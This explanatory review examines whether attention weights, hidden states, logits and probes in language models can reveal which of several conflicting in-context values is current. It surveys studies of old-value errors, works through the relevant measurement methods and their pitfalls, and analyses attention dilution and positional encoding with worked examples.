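# Whether a language model's internal confidence signals can tell which of several conflicting values in its context is correct

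## The task and the signals that researchers measure

A language model, the kind of program behind ChatGPT and Claude, writes its answer piece by piece, predicting each piece from the text that comes before it. The text that a user supplies is the prompt, and a prompt often holds several answers to one question. A list of office-holders is the plainest case:

> President of Italy: Ciampi. President of Italy: Napolitano. President of Italy: Mattarella. Each entry replaces the one before it. Who is the president of Italy now?

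Ciampi, Napolitano and Mattarella are all *candidate values*, meaning values that the context gives for the fact in question. Mattarella is the correct answer because it is the *current value*, the one that the latest valid update assigns. Ciampi and Napolitano are *old values*, which later updates have replaced but which remain in the prompt. A model that replies "Napolitano" makes an *old-value error*, because it returns an old value of the right fact. The same situation often arises in ordinary use, such as when a user changes a dietary preference halfway through a conversation, a hospital chart gains a new blood-pressure reading, or a search tool returns two documents that contradict each other. With contradictory documents, the order in which they appear may not settle which one is right.

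Old-value errors are hard to catch from the answer alone because the wrong answer is a name that appears in the prompt. Researchers have therefore looked for an *internal signal*, meaning a quantity from inside the model or from its output scores that marks the right value, or at least behaves differently when the answer is wrong. Some experiments, including one that repeatedly updated a single fact, have instead found that such signals flatten on wrong answers.

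### How models handle accumulating updates

Real presidents make poor test material because a model may have learned the answer in training. Wang and Sun (2025), in *Unable to Forget*, used random words instead. Their design comes from the psychology of memory, where "proactive interference" means that earlier learning disrupts later learning. Their main experiment tracked 46 categories, such as visual art or landform, and gave each one between 3 and 400 successive values in shuffled order. In their sample prompt, visual art goes from Braque to Pollock to Basquiat to seascape. At the end, the model had to give the latest value of every category.

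Accuracy fell roughly linearly with the logarithm of the number of updates, so each doubling of the list lowered it by about the same number of percentage points. Larger models declined more slowly. In the medium-sized group, all but one model had dropped to zero accuracy by 400 updates. When there were few updates, the wrong answers were mostly values from just before the correct one. With more updates, they came from much earlier in the list.

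Longer lists also make prompts longer, so prompt length could also explain the errors. Wang and Sun held the text constant and varied only how many of the 46 categories the question asked about. Llama 4 Maverick, a model from Meta, scored nearly 100% when it had to report two categories and under 5% when it had to report all 46. Length therefore cannot be the only cause, but the experiment did not vary the number of old values behind each answer. Guo, Fang and colleagues (2026) compared equally long prompts with and without old values in *When Context Changes*. OpenAI's GPT-4o and open models with around 70 billion parameters made errors when a prompt held 64 old values of one fact, but they answered every prompt of the same length correctly when it contained no updates.

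Instructions helped little. When Wang and Sun inserted a sentence telling the model to forget all previous values of a category, accuracy at 100 updates rose by less than ten percentage points, and the errors clustered around the values just before the instruction. A fake question and answer in the middle of the stream, which made the earlier updates look like a finished task, was more effective. With it, Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash did as well at 150 updates as it otherwise did at 30 to 45. Models could also correctly state that the answer was at the end of the list, but this did not improve their retrieval.

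Those experiments ended in May 2025, and newer models have raised the threshold. On prompts with 256 old values, Guo and colleagues found that GPT-4o returned an old value 32 times out of 36, while GPT-5 and Gemini made no errors. Strong models still make many errors on harder material. In warehouse and software-build logs with 2,048 operations, GPT-5.6 Sol correctly answered 9 of 40 questions about the current state and Claude Opus 4.8 answered 18, though nine of Opus's responses hit the length limit. Both models answered all 40 correctly when the prompt stated the final situation.

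In *LLMs Remember First, Forget Last*, Chattaraj and Raj (2026) asked 39 models for the first and last values of a category in the same kind of shuffled stream. Average accuracy on the first value was 96% with 50 values per category and 24.6% with 300. Average accuracy on the last value fell from 94% with three values per category to 3% with 300. Over the whole range, all 39 models did better on first values, but the size of the gap varied greatly. OpenAI's o1, which reasons at length before it answers, had the highest accuracy on first values but ranked 35th on last values, while Claude Opus 4.5 did almost equally well on both.

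The two papers disagree about how much model size matters. Wang and Sun found that bigger models were less likely to answer with old values. Chattaraj and Raj found that parameter count explained only 6% of the variation in last-value scores, and they suggest as a reason that their sample contained more "mixture-of-experts" models, which use only a fraction of their parameters on any given token. The papers also disagree about how often models invent values. Chattaraj and Raj sorted 15,162 wrong answers from 54 models. On last-value questions, 56.1% of the errors were old values of the right category, 42.5% contained no value at all, and 0.2% were values absent from the prompt. That 0.2% is hard to reconcile with Wang and Sun's finding that invented values became common under the heaviest loads.

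Chattaraj and Raj report that more than 97% of the wrong answers carried no sign of uncertainty. They had a second language model search the answers for explicit refusals. It found them in 8.6% of the cases where a model failed to produce a last value, and in none of the cases where a model failed to produce a first value. That is roughly 360 refusals, a little over 2% of all the errors, which is presumably where the 97% comes from. But nearly half of the errors contained no value at all, which makes it hard to call them confident mistakes. More important for this report, the figure describes only the wording of the answers. Chattaraj and Raj measured no attention weights, hidden states or token probabilities, and they list the lack of attention probing among their limitations. A model can write "Napolitano" without any hedge while its internal scores put Napolitano barely ahead of Mattarella.

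### From the prompt to one answer token

To see where those scores come from, it helps to follow a single answer through the model. The numbers below are invented.

The model first cuts the prompt into *tokens*, which are words or pieces of words. Suppose each surname is one token. The model turns every token into a vector, a long list of numbers, and passes these vectors through a stack of *layers*. The vector at a given position after a given layer is the *hidden state* there. *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of the field by Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), explains that each layer adds to the old hidden state the output of an attention step and the output of a small network that processes each position on its own. The hidden state that matters most here is the one at the *answer position*, the last token before the reply begins.

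Attention is the step that moves information between positions, and each layer has many *attention heads* that do this in parallel. A head computes a *query* vector from the answer position and a *key* vector from every position up to that point. Multiplying the query with a key, and dividing by the square root of the vectors' length, gives a score s for that position. The *softmax* function then turns the scores into shares that add up to 1:

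attention weight on position j = exp(s_j) / (sum of exp(s_k) over all positions k)

If we consider only the three names, and their scores are 1 for Ciampi, 2 for Napolitano and 3 for Mattarella, the attention weights are 0.09, 0.24 and 0.67. The head mixes the three positions' *value vectors* in these proportions and adds the result, after one more multiplication, to the hidden state at the answer position. (A value vector is the content that a head passes along and is unrelated to the candidate values.) Scores of 1.9, 2.1 and 2.0 would instead give weights of 0.30, 0.37 and 0.33. This is a *flat signal*, in which the candidate values get nearly equal scores.

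A model has hundreds of attention heads or more, so "the attention on Mattarella" is either the weight from a head that someone chose or an average over heads. Attention weights also leave out the size of the vectors they multiply, as Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues (2024) point out in *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models*. A weight of 0.67 on a short vector can change the hidden state less than a weight of 0.24 on a long one.

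After the last layer, the model converts the hidden state at the answer position into one raw score, or *logit*, for every token in its vocabulary. If Mattarella gets 5, Napolitano 4 and Ciampi 1, with everything else far below, a second softmax turns these into *token probabilities* of 0.72, 0.27 and 0.01. The model answers "Mattarella", and its *confidence*, the probability it gives to its own answer, is 0.72. For answers that span several tokens, studies use different rules to combine the token probabilities. The 0.72 need not match the 0.67 from the attention head, because all the other heads and layers also contribute to the final hidden state.

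### Probes, scores and replacements

Anyone with access to the model can read its attention weights and token probabilities directly. Hidden states are harder to use because each is a list of several thousand numbers that can't be interpreted on its own. Researchers usually interpret them with a *linear probe*, a simple classifier trained on hidden states. For each possible value, the probe learns one weight per number in the hidden state, plus a constant. A softmax then converts the resulting weighted sums into probabilities. After training on many prompts for which the experimenter knows the current value, a probe might take the hidden state from a new prompt and assign "Mattarella" a probability of 0.8.

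A high probe score can mislead because the probe may have learned something other than what the experimenter intended. In *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, Hewitt and Liang (2019) trained a probe on grammatical categories and got 97.2% accuracy, then trained a similar probe on labels they had randomly assigned to words and still got 71.2%. Only the 26-point difference counts as evidence about the model. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) uses a similar control for hidden states along a chain of reasoning. Success was more common at early positions, so a probe could have scored well just by detecting the position. The paper therefore shuffles the labels within each position, trains a control probe on them, and subtracts the control probe's score.

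Finding information with a probe also doesn't show that the model uses it. Barez and colleagues stress that a hidden state may contain information left over from earlier processing that no later step uses.

Most studies report the *AUROC* to measure how well a signal separates correct answers from wrong ones. It is the probability that a randomly chosen correct answer scores higher than a randomly chosen wrong one. A value of 0.5 is chance, and 1 is perfect separation. If three correct answers score 0.9, 0.8 and 0.4 and two wrong ones score 0.7 and 0.3, the correct answer scores higher in five of the six pairs, so the AUROC is 0.83.

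AUROC depends only on how confidence ranks the answers. A model with 99% confidence in every correct answer and 98% in every wrong one would have a perfect AUROC, but its confidence would be useless as a probability. *Calibration error* measures how far confidence is from actual accuracy. Researchers group answers by confidence, take the gap between average confidence and accuracy in each group, and average the gaps, weighted by group size. If a model gives ten answers at 90% confidence and six are correct, its calibration error is 0.3.

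All of these measurements are taken while the model runs undisturbed. *Component replacement*, also called activation patching, instead changes some of the model's internal states and measures the effect on its output. *How to use and interpret activation patching* (Heimersheim and Nanda, 2024) illustrates the method with two landmarks. A researcher runs the model on "The Louvre is in" and saves its internal states, then runs it on "The Colosseum is in" but overwrites one part, such as the output of one layer, with the saved version. If the logit for "Paris" rises relative to the logit for "Rome", that part carries information about which landmark the sentence is about.

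For errors, researchers copy a part from a successful run into a failed one. Guo and colleagues score the result by the gap g, the current value's logit minus the old value's:

recovery = 100 × (g after replacement − g in the failed run) / (g in the successful run − g in the failed run)

Suppose g is −1 in the failed run, where the model answers Napolitano, and 3 in the successful run. If replacing one layer's output raises g to 2, recovery is 75% and the answer changes to Mattarella. At 20% recovery, g would be −0.2 and the answer would still be Napolitano.

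Copying a part from the successful run into the failed one tests whether that part is enough to restore the right answer, while copying in the other direction tests whether the right answer depends on it. If two parts are both necessary, restoring only one of them does not bring back the right answer, so an experimenter who copied only in the first direction would wrongly conclude that neither matters. Heimersheim and Nanda also warn that when an experimenter disables the usual heads, backup heads take over part of their work, which makes the usual heads look less important than they are. The method finds only the parts that handle the difference between the two prompts, so an experimenter who chooses the prompts carelessly will answer a different question from the one they intended.

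### Four questions that are easy to confuse

Someone who asks whether a model's internals "reveal" an old-value error may mean any of these:

- Does the signal register that the candidate values conflict?
- Does it predict that the answer is wrong?
- Does it identify the correct value?
- Does it show what caused the error?

A signal can detect conflict well without predicting errors. In a hypothetical test, a model gets 200 prompts, half naming one president and half naming three. One attention head puts 0.95 of its weight on the name in the single-name prompts. In the three-name prompts it spreads its weight about evenly, whether or not the model then answers correctly. The head's weights clearly separate the two kinds of prompt, but among the three-name prompts they predict errors no better than chance, with an AUROC of about 0.5.

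On the three-name prompts, the model's confidence averages 0.9 on correct answers and 0.5 on wrong ones, so low confidence is a good sign of an error, but it doesn't show which name is correct. On a typical wrong answer, the probabilities are 0.5 for Napolitano, 0.3 for Ciampi and 0.2 for Mattarella, who is the correct answer. The top score belongs to a wrong name, as it must whenever a model picks its most probable token and errs, and so does the second-highest score. With only two candidate values, if the model has picked one of them and is wrong, the other is right, so detecting the error is nearly the same as finding the correct value. A result from a two-value experiment therefore may not hold for a longer list.

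A probe on the same failed run might return Mattarella with a probability of 0.8. This would identify the correct value, and a mismatch between the probe's output and the model's answer would also predict the error. *Attention Deficits in Language Models* (Karim, Sheaib and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar result in cases where a real model had picked the wrong candidate from a long context. In Qwen2.5-3B, a small open model from Alibaba, a linear probe on the last layer recovered the correct value 74% of the time, against 2% by chance.

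The probe's success does not explain why the model answered incorrectly. The heads that feed the answer may have given too much weight to the old names, or a late layer may have boosted Napolitano for some unrelated reason. The probe would return Mattarella in either case. Distinguishing these causes requires an intervention such as component replacement. This method needs a successful run to copy from and an experimenter who already knows the right answer, so researchers can use it to explain an error in the laboratory but not to warn a user about one.

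## Repeated updates of one fact: signals on right and wrong answers

Qiao, Guo and colleagues (2026) report in *Diagnosing Retrieval Bias Under Multiple In-Context Knowledge Updates in Large Language Models* that internal signals flatten on wrong answers. They gave models long lists of values for a single fact and asked for the first and last values. In two small open models, they compared attention weights, hidden states and logits between runs that returned the last value and runs that did not.

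### The lists and the questions

Their sample prompt is a longer version of the Italian list, with thirteen names from Alcide De Gasperi to Sergio Mattarella. The instructions define the earliest value as the first in the list and the latest as the last, so the correct answer doesn't depend on interpretation. The model has to copy both values into labelled fields of one JSON object, or write UNKNOWN.

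Asking for both values helps rule out a misread prompt as the cause of errors on the latest value, since a model that returns the earliest value has evidently understood the format. But the earliest value comes first in the JSON object, so the model has just written an old value when it starts on the current one. Guo and colleagues found that mentioning an old value late in their dialogues made old-value errors more common, so the answer format may itself be lowering accuracy on the latest value.

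The main dataset has 200 synthetic sequences of words, with 32, 64, 128, 256 or 512 updates. The first value counts as an update, so a sequence with 32 updates holds one current value and 31 old ones.

A second dataset has 164 real-world sequences, which are much shorter, averaging 8.77 updates and ranging from 2 to 70. They come from *EvolveBench* (Zhu, Liao and colleagues, 2025), a test of how models handle facts that change over time. Zhu and colleagues took histories of countries, companies, organizations and athletes from Wikidata, the structured database linked to Wikipedia. They corrected the athletes' careers with data from a sports site because Wikidata's dates were often wrong, for instance when a football player was on loan. Such errors have little effect on the scoring here, since the correct answer is whichever value comes last in the list.

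### Accuracy on the first and last values

At 32 updates, Meta's Llama-3.1-8B returned the earliest value correctly 98.33% of the time and the latest value 4.50% of the time. The latter is little better than picking one of the 32 values at random, which would be right 3.1% of the time. Alibaba's Qwen2.5-7B scored 99.33% on the earliest value and 18.67% on the latest. Larger models did much better on the latest value, with Llama-3.1-70B at 72.17% and Qwen3-235B at 80.67%, but both scored 100% on the earliest.

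Qiao and colleagues subtract accuracy on the latest value from accuracy on the earliest to get an "earliest-latest accuracy gap". Across 13 models, this gap widened quickly between 32 and 128 updates, and for many it levelled off from 256. It often exceeded 60 percentage points in the smaller and mid-sized Llama and Qwen models. Llama-3.1-405B, GPT-5 nano and Gemini 2.5 Flash had much smaller gaps at every length. Chattaraj and Raj also found better recall of first values.

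The very low scores at 32 updates may be partly due to the order of the lists. Accuracy declined gradually when Wang and Sun shuffled their updates, but when they presented them in strict sequence, it stayed almost perfect up to a threshold and then dropped abruptly to nearly zero. The threshold was higher for larger models. A list about a single fact is also unshuffled, so if it produces the same kind of threshold, the two small models had probably passed theirs before 32 updates.

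On the real-world sequences, Llama-3.1-8B got 75.61% of the latest values right and Qwen2.5-7B got 88.41%. Most of these sequences are short, and the models may also have learned some answers in training. When Zhu and colleagues asked who held a position on a given date, without supplying any text, Llama-3.1-8B was right 48% of the time and Qwen2.5-7B 33%. Prior knowledge therefore can't easily explain why Qwen did better on the sequences, since Llama did better without the text.

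Qiao and colleagues also had GPT-4.1 nano rewrite the real-world lists as continuous stories. The gap remained, though accuracy changed. The sample story includes an explicit statement near its end that Mattarella is the current president.

### Where the wrong answers fall

The two small models fail in different ways. When asked for the latest value after 32 updates, Llama almost always gives a value from the list, but its answers are scattered over the list and lean towards the beginning. Qwen's answers cluster near the end, so many of its errors are values close to the latest one. However, a noticeable share of Qwen's answers match none of the 32 values.

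Guo and colleagues did not see this last kind of error in the same Qwen model. Of its 333 wrong answers in their simple overwriting task, 331 were old values of the right fact, and none was absent from the prompt. The permission to write UNKNOWN could explain the difference, since that reply would also fall outside the list. If so, some of Qwen's errors were abstentions, which are much better than invented names.

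### How the signals are computed

For the internal measurements, Qiao and colleagues used only these two models and only lists with 32 updates. Number the candidate values i = 1 to 32, where 32 is the current value. Let a(ℓ, h, i) be the attention that head h in layer ℓ gives to candidate i when the model is about to answer. There are two ways of averaging it:

layer score(ℓ, i) = (sum of a(ℓ, h, i) over all heads h) / (number of heads)

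head score(h, i) = (sum of a(ℓ, h, i) over all layers ℓ) / (number of layers)

The layer score is the average attention weight that the heads in one layer give a candidate. Qwen2.5-7B has 28 layers with 28 heads each, and Llama-3.1-8B has 32 layers with 32 heads each. The head score instead combines all heads with the same number, such as head 5 of every layer. This grouping is odd because the number is only a label. Head 5 in layer 2 and head 5 in layer 20 learn separate parameters and may do unrelated work.

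The second signal compares hidden states. Let r be the hidden state at the answer position in some layer, and c_i the hidden state at candidate i in the same layer:

similarity(i) = (r · c_i) / (|r| × |c_i|)

This is the *cosine similarity*, which measures how closely two vectors point in the same direction, regardless of their length. It is 1 for vectors in the same direction and 0 for vectors at right angles. If the answer position has taken on the content of "Mattarella", its hidden state might have a similarity of 0.6 with the hidden state at Mattarella's place in the list and 0.3 with those at the other places (invented numbers). The main comparison averages the similarities over layers and runs.

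Unlike a linear probe, cosine similarity involves no training, so there is no classifier that could learn something unintended. But a model may represent "the answer is Mattarella" quite differently from the name in the list, in which case cosine similarity may miss it even though a probe can learn to detect it.

The third signal is the average raw score of a candidate's tokens:

mean logit(i) = (sum of the logits of candidate i's tokens) / (number of tokens in candidate i)

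A surname split into two tokens with logits 6 and 4 has a mean logit of 5. Averaging lets the experimenter compare names of different lengths. Every candidate gets a score, so the experimenter can also see which ones scored close to the highest.

The confidence score, by contrast, concerns only the answer that the model gave. For an answer of one token, with z for a logit, it is:

confidence = exp(z_answer) / (sum of exp(z_k) over all possible answers k)

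In the plots, any candidate the model did not choose in a given run gets a confidence of 0, so the score doesn't rank the other 31 values.

### Attention mostly follows the answer

When the answer is correct, attention in both models peaks at the current value, whether averaged over heads or over layers. When the answer is wrong, Qwen's attention stays near the end of the list but spreads over several neighbouring candidates, while Llama's is higher on early candidates and low on late ones.

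Both patterns closely resemble the distribution of the answers. Where Llama's answers are skewed towards the beginning of the list, its attention is also skewed towards that wrong part, so "flat" describes it poorly. Attention of this kind seems to show which answer the model will give, whether or not it is correct. Replacing Llama's answer with its most attended candidate would often just produce another old value.

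Qwen's attention is more informative, since it narrows 32 candidates down to the last few. But the current value is always last in the list, so a head that favours recent text will also favour the correct value. Distinguishing recency from correctness would require lists where the current value appears elsewhere, for instance because the final line cancels an update and restores an earlier value.

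### The match between layers and answers

Qiao and colleagues also asked how early in the computation attention settles on the eventual answer. In each layer they took the candidate with the highest layer score and checked whether the model went on to return it:

match rate(ℓ) = (runs in which layer ℓ's most attended candidate is the answer) / (all runs)

This rate goes up and down across the layers and becomes steadier only in the deeper ones. In Qwen, it is relatively high at layer 8 and low at layer 12. In Llama, it is high at layer 5 and also low at layer 12. Qiao and colleagues suggest that early layers may determine a model's answer and that later layers then move attention elsewhere to combine more complex information. They add that the match rate might be an early sign of whether an answer is reliable.

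The evidence for that last suggestion is weak. A layer that matches a wrong answer picks out a wrong value, so a high match rate alone does not show that answers are correct. Matches would help only if they were clearly more common on correct answers than on wrong ones. Even then, a user could check for a match only after the model had answered.

Attention and answer can also match without being linked in individual runs. Suppose a layer's most attended candidate is always the last one, and the model returns the last one in 40% of runs. The match rate is then 40%, even though the most attended candidate never varies and so can't predict which runs will return the last one. An experimenter could detect this with a shuffled control, like the one Hewitt and Liang recommend for probes, by pairing each run's attention with the answer from another run and measuring how far the match rate falls.

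Qiao and colleagues plotted 100 individual runs for each model, drawn at random. Llama's sample contained 8 correct answers, roughly what its accuracy predicts. Its accuracy of 4.50% on 200 sequences means only nine correct answers, so its averages for correct answers must rest on very little data. Qwen's sample contained 36 correct answers, about twice as many as its accuracy of 18.67% predicts. A surplus that large would occur by chance in fewer than one in a thousand draws, so the plotted runs may differ from those used to calculate accuracy.

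### Similarity, logits and confidence

Hidden-state similarity comes closest to the pattern in the paper's main finding. On correct answers, the hidden state at the answer position is more similar to the current value than to any other candidate. On wrong answers, the averaged similarity curve is flatter, with weaker peaks.

In Qwen, the difference is already visible in the first six layers, where similarity has a pronounced peak at the current value in correct runs but is nearly flat on average in wrong runs. In the middle layers, from 6 to 20, similarity to the earliest candidates rises in both groups. Qiao and colleagues attribute this to the prompt, which also asks for the earliest value and may briefly activate it. In the last seven layers, the curve again resembles that of the first layers but slopes upwards towards the end of the list. Qwen's hidden states seem to retain the rough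 location of the answer even in some runs where the model misses the exact value. In Llama, by contrast, similarity to late candidates weakens in deeper layers.

The mean logits show much the same pattern. When a model is right, the current value has a clearly higher logit than the rest. When it is wrong, the mean logits are much flatter, and neither the current value nor any one old value stands out.

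Part of this contrast follows from how the runs were sorted. Qiao and colleagues ran the models at temperature zero, so they always wrote the token with the highest logit. The runs in which the model wrote the current value are therefore largely those in which that value had the highest logit, which makes a peak in that group almost guaranteed. The flat average on wrong answers is more interesting, although it may hide sharp peaks that fall on different candidates in different runs.

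Confidence differs more between the two models than between right and wrong answers. Qwen usually gives its answer a high probability, and often does so when the answer is wrong. Llama's confidence is lower overall, which is appropriate given its 4.50% accuracy, but this doesn't show that Llama assigns higher confidence to its correct answers than to its wrong ones.

A common safety measure is to have a model decline to answer when its confidence falls below a threshold. Qiao and colleagues conclude that the usefulness of this measure for this task may depend heavily on the model. A threshold of 0.8, for example, could let most of Qwen's errors through while blocking some of Llama's correct answers. Their comparison uses plots of the score distributions, so they don't provide an AUROC-style estimate of how often a threshold would separate right answers from wrong ones.

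### Changing the prompt

Because the signals offered no obvious place to intervene inside the model, Qiao and colleagues tried to improve the answers by changing the prompt. They tested three standard techniques: asking for step-by-step reasoning, giving two worked examples, and numbering the records. They also tested four techniques that imitate human memory strategies. In "rehearsal", for example, they told the model to repeat each new pair three times without writing the repetitions down. In "memory integration", they told it to link the values into a chain in which each one revises the one before.

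The table gives accuracy on the latest value, in percent, for the synthetic sequences.

| Model | Original prompt | Two examples | Memory integration | Numbered records |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 4.50 | 8.67 | 4.83 | 2.83 |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 72.17 | 76.50 | 68.67 | 38.33 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 18.67 | 22.67 | 25.83 | 17.83 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 27.00 | 30.83 | 33.67 | 47.00 |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 57.33 | 51.67 | 57.17 | 56.17 |
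| Qwen2.5-72B | 55.33 | 66.67 | 52.00 | 27.00 |
| Qwen3-235B | 80.67 | 84.00 | 86.17 | 66.00 |

Two worked examples helped six of the seven models, usually by about four percentage points. Memory integration helped three Qwen models by between five and eight points, made almost no difference to Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-32B, and slightly hurt the other two.

Numbering the records had the largest effects, and most of them were harmful. Llama-3.1-70B's accuracy in returning the last value fell from 72.17% to 38.33%, and Qwen2.5-72B's fell from 55.33% to 27.00%, though both models still returned every earliest value correctly. Qwen2.5-14B's accuracy rose from 27.00% to 47.00%, the largest improvement in the experiment. Because the effect differs between models, a developer would have to test numbering on the model in question.

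Rehearsal and step-by-step reasoning had little effect. The result for rehearsal is unsurprising, because a person who silently repeats a word gets more exposure to it, while a model that is not allowed to write out the repetitions still processes each record only once, as part of the prompt.

On the real-world sequences, worked examples and memory integration each raised Llama-3.1-8B's accuracy from 75.61% to 84.76% (15 more correct answers out of 164) and Qwen2.5-7B's from 88.41% to 89.02% (one more).

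### Does the evidence for the current value collapse?

Qiao and colleagues conclude that when a model fails to return the current value, its "evidence chain for the latest candidate systematically collapses". They mean that the signals flatten, their peaks become unstable, and the layers no longer agree with one another. They also argue that no single layer or module causes the failure. On their account, the model loses track of the current value across many layers, from its internal representation to its final choice, and no candidate gains a decisive advantage.

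For Llama, this is at least a fair description of the averages. For Qwen, "collapses" seems too strong, because its attention and deep hidden states still favour the end of the list when the answer is wrong. Its high confidence in wrong answers is also hard to reconcile with a contest that no value wins. A flat cosine doesn't mean that the information is gone. Guo and colleagues trained a linear probe on a different task, which used dialogues about changing preferences. On runs where the model had answered with an old value, the probe assigned the current value an average probability of 84.8% in Qwen and 82.2% in Llama.

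Measurements of an undisturbed model can't support the claim that no single part causes the failure, because one faulty component in an early layer could disturb everything after it and produce the same flat curves throughout the model. Qiao and colleagues acknowledge in their limitations that their internal analyses are mainly correlational and cover few model families, which they say rules out strong causal claims about the mechanism. They recommend that future work use controlled interventions and ablations, in which the experimenter disables parts of the model, to find out which signals the answer depends on.

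## Two reasons why a signal can look flat

The flat curves that Qiao and colleagues found on wrong answers are averages over many runs. An average could be flat because the candidate values had nearly equal scores in each run, or because each run had a sharp peak but on a different old value. Flatness could serve as a warning only in the first case, since someone who monitors one answer at a time could notice a near-tie but would see a sharp peak in the second case.

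Qiao and colleagues do not separate these two explanations. The examples below use invented scores to show how each one works. Unless a paper is named, the conclusions drawn from them are inferences, not published findings.

### Competition within one answer

Guo and colleagues work out the effect of extra old values in a simplified model with a single attention step. They assume that each position passes on its own value unchanged, and that the model returns a value with a probability equal to its attention weight. Suppose that k old values all have the attention score μ and the current value has the score μ + Δ, so Δ is its advantage. The temperature T divides every score before the softmax, and ordinary attention corresponds to T = 1. The current value's share of the attention is then

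share = exp((μ + Δ)/T) / (exp((μ + Δ)/T) + k × exp(μ/T))

Dividing the top and the bottom by exp((μ + Δ)/T) gives

share = 1 / (1 + k × exp(−Δ/T))

With Δ = 3 and T = 1, each old value gets about a twentieth of the current value's weight. The current value gets 95% of the attention when there is one old value, 72% when there are eight, and 39% when there are 31, as in Qiao and colleagues' lists of 32 updates. The current value's score is the same in all three cases.

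Real old values have different scores. If these scores all lie within ε of μ, Guo and colleagues show that the share lies between the results for Δ − ε and Δ + ε. With Δ = 3, ε = 1 and 31 old values, the share is between 19% and 64%.

Solving the formula for Δ shows how large an advantage the current value needs in order to keep a share p:

Δ = T × (ln k + ln(p / (1 − p)))

To get 95% of the attention, the current value needs a score advantage of 2.9 over one old value, 6.4 over 31 and 9.2 over 511. The required advantage grows only with the logarithm of the number of old values, but it has no upper limit. *Softmax is not Enough (for Sharp Size Generalisation)* (2024) proves that attention scores are bounded in any transformer with a finite vocabulary, and that every item's weight therefore eventually shrinks in proportion to 1/n as the number of items n grows. This guarantees flat attention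 in a long enough list, but does not establish whether 32 values are enough.

Lowering the temperature counteracts the dilution. Halving T in the example with 31 old values raises the current value's share from 39% to 93%. *Attention at Absolute Zero* (Mohsenvand, 2026) shows the same effect in small networks that decide whether any two cards on a table complete a set with a card in hand. Six networks trained with 8 cards on the table averaged 72.0% accuracy with 364 cards. Multiplying their attention scores by 8, which is the same as dividing the temperature by 8, raised their average to 99.7% without retraining.

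### Why the latest value need not score highest

Under the formula, adding unrelated lines to the prompt should not change the odds between the current value and the old values, because it reduces the attention to each in the same proportion. Yet in Guo and colleagues' overwriting task, Qwen2.5-7B's accuracy with two old values fell from 91% to 70% as the prompt grew from 20 to 80 lines. Almost all of its errors in that task were old values, so the extra lines probably changed the scores themselves, possibly through position.

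Llama and Qwen models use *rotary position encoding*. It treats the numbers in each query and key as pairs, and rotates each pair by an angle that depends on the token's position. The score between a query and a key then depends on the distance d between them:

score(d) = sum over pairs b of w_b × cos(d × θ_b + ψ_b)

Here θ_b is the angle by which pair b turns per token. The strength w_b and the starting angle ψ_b depend on the content of the query and key. Each cosine rises and falls with distance, so a shorter distance does not guarantee a higher score.

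Guo and colleagues give an example with a single pair that completes a rotation every ten tokens, with w = 1, ψ = 0 and T = 1. If the current value is one token from the answer position and an old value is five tokens from it, their scores are 0.81 and −1, which gives the current value odds of about 6 to 1. Adding five tokens before the answer changes the distances to six and ten. The scores become −0.81 and 1, so the odds reverse to about 6 to 1 for the old value, although the order of the two values has not changed.

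Real heads combine many pairs that turn at very different speeds. With Llama 3's settings and a text of 32,768 tokens, the fastest pair completes more than 5,215 rotations and the slowest about a hundredth of one. *RoPE at the End of Its Rope?* (Wu, Du and Peng, 2026) explains that the fast pairs distinguish neighbouring positions but make the score fluctuate, while the slow pairs are stable but hardly change from one position to the next. Across 49 long-context task settings, the paper found that this weak discrimination between neighbours was the main problem in retrieval tasks. That would be consistent with the way Qwen spreads its attention over the last few values in a list, although successive values there are several tokens apart and nobody has tested the connection.

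Du, Harris and colleagues (2026), in *RoPE Distinguishes Neither Positions Nor Tokens in Long Contexts, Provably*, prove a more drastic result for very long texts. As the context grows, the probability that attention fails to favour a nearer position over a much farther one approaches 0.5, or chance. But this result describes a limit, and a list of 32 short records takes up only a few hundred tokens. Guo and colleagues also point out that a single head may consistently favour recent positions at the distances that occur in practice, and that a full model can learn to track order by other means.

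Llama-3.1-8B has some information about order, since it almost always gets the earliest value right. A model whose scores ignored order would do as badly on the earliest value as on the latest. Rotary encoding therefore removes a reason to expect Llama to favor the latest value, but it doesn't explain why Llama does badly specifically at the end of a short list.

### Dilution alone does not change the winner

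With 31 old values, the current value gets 39% of the attention, less than the 61% that the old values get together. But each old value gets only 2%, so the current value still has 20 times the weight of any one of them. A model that copies the value it attends to most would answer correctly, and would still do so with 500 old values.

Guo and colleagues' simplified model produces errors only because it draws its answer at random in proportion to the attention weights. In their own experiments, as in Qiao and colleagues', the language models normally wrote the highest-scoring token at every step. If the attention weights carried over unchanged into the answer probabilities, as the simplified model assumes, adding equally weak old values would never cause an error under this rule. Competition can therefore explain why attention looks flat, but it can't explain a wrong answer on its own.

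Mohsenvand's experiments support the distinction between a diluted signal and a wrong ranking. One network, trained on sets of at most 16 items, had to pick the item with the highest priority. It used a soft count of each item's rivals and got only 42% of sets right at 4,096 items. When Mohsenvand read the same network's comparisons at zero temperature, so that only the best match counted, accuracy was at least 99.96% at every size. The network had therefore learned the right comparisons, and the errors came from dilution in the soft count. That count added up thousands of small contributions, whereas a language model that copies a name needs only the right name to come first. These networks are also much smaller and simpler than language models.

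Noise in the scores can rank an old value above the current one. Suppose the current value's score is 3 and the scores of k old values are independent and normally distributed with mean 0 and standard deviation σ. The probability that the current value beats all the old ones is Φ(3/σ)^k, where Φ(x) is the probability that a standard normal variable is below x. The table compares this probability with the noise-free attention share.

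| Old values | Attention share without noise | Chance of the highest score, σ = 1 | Chance of the highest score, σ = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 95% | 99.9% | 93% |
| 8 | 72% | 99% | 58% |
| 31 | 39% | 96% | 12% |

With σ = 2, the highest of 31 old scores averages about 4.1, so it usually exceeds the current value's score of 3. Having more old values makes an unusually high score more likely, even though a typical old value scores no higher than before.

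*Beyond Multiplicity Correction* (Park, 2026) proves a related result for an idealized attention step with normally distributed scores. Dividing each distractor's weight by the size of its group cancels the advantage that distractors get from their number. But the highest individual scores remain, and if the relevant item's score is below a certain threshold, retrieval fails at every temperature, even one chosen with full knowledge of the scores. This limits the benefit of sharper attention, which helps when the current value has the highest score but many distractors dilute its weight, and hurts when a distractor scores higher.

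The calculation with independent noise probably exaggerates the danger for a list of updates. All the records in such a list name the same fact, so some of the variation will raise or lower all their scores together, and only variation that differs between records can change how the scores rank.

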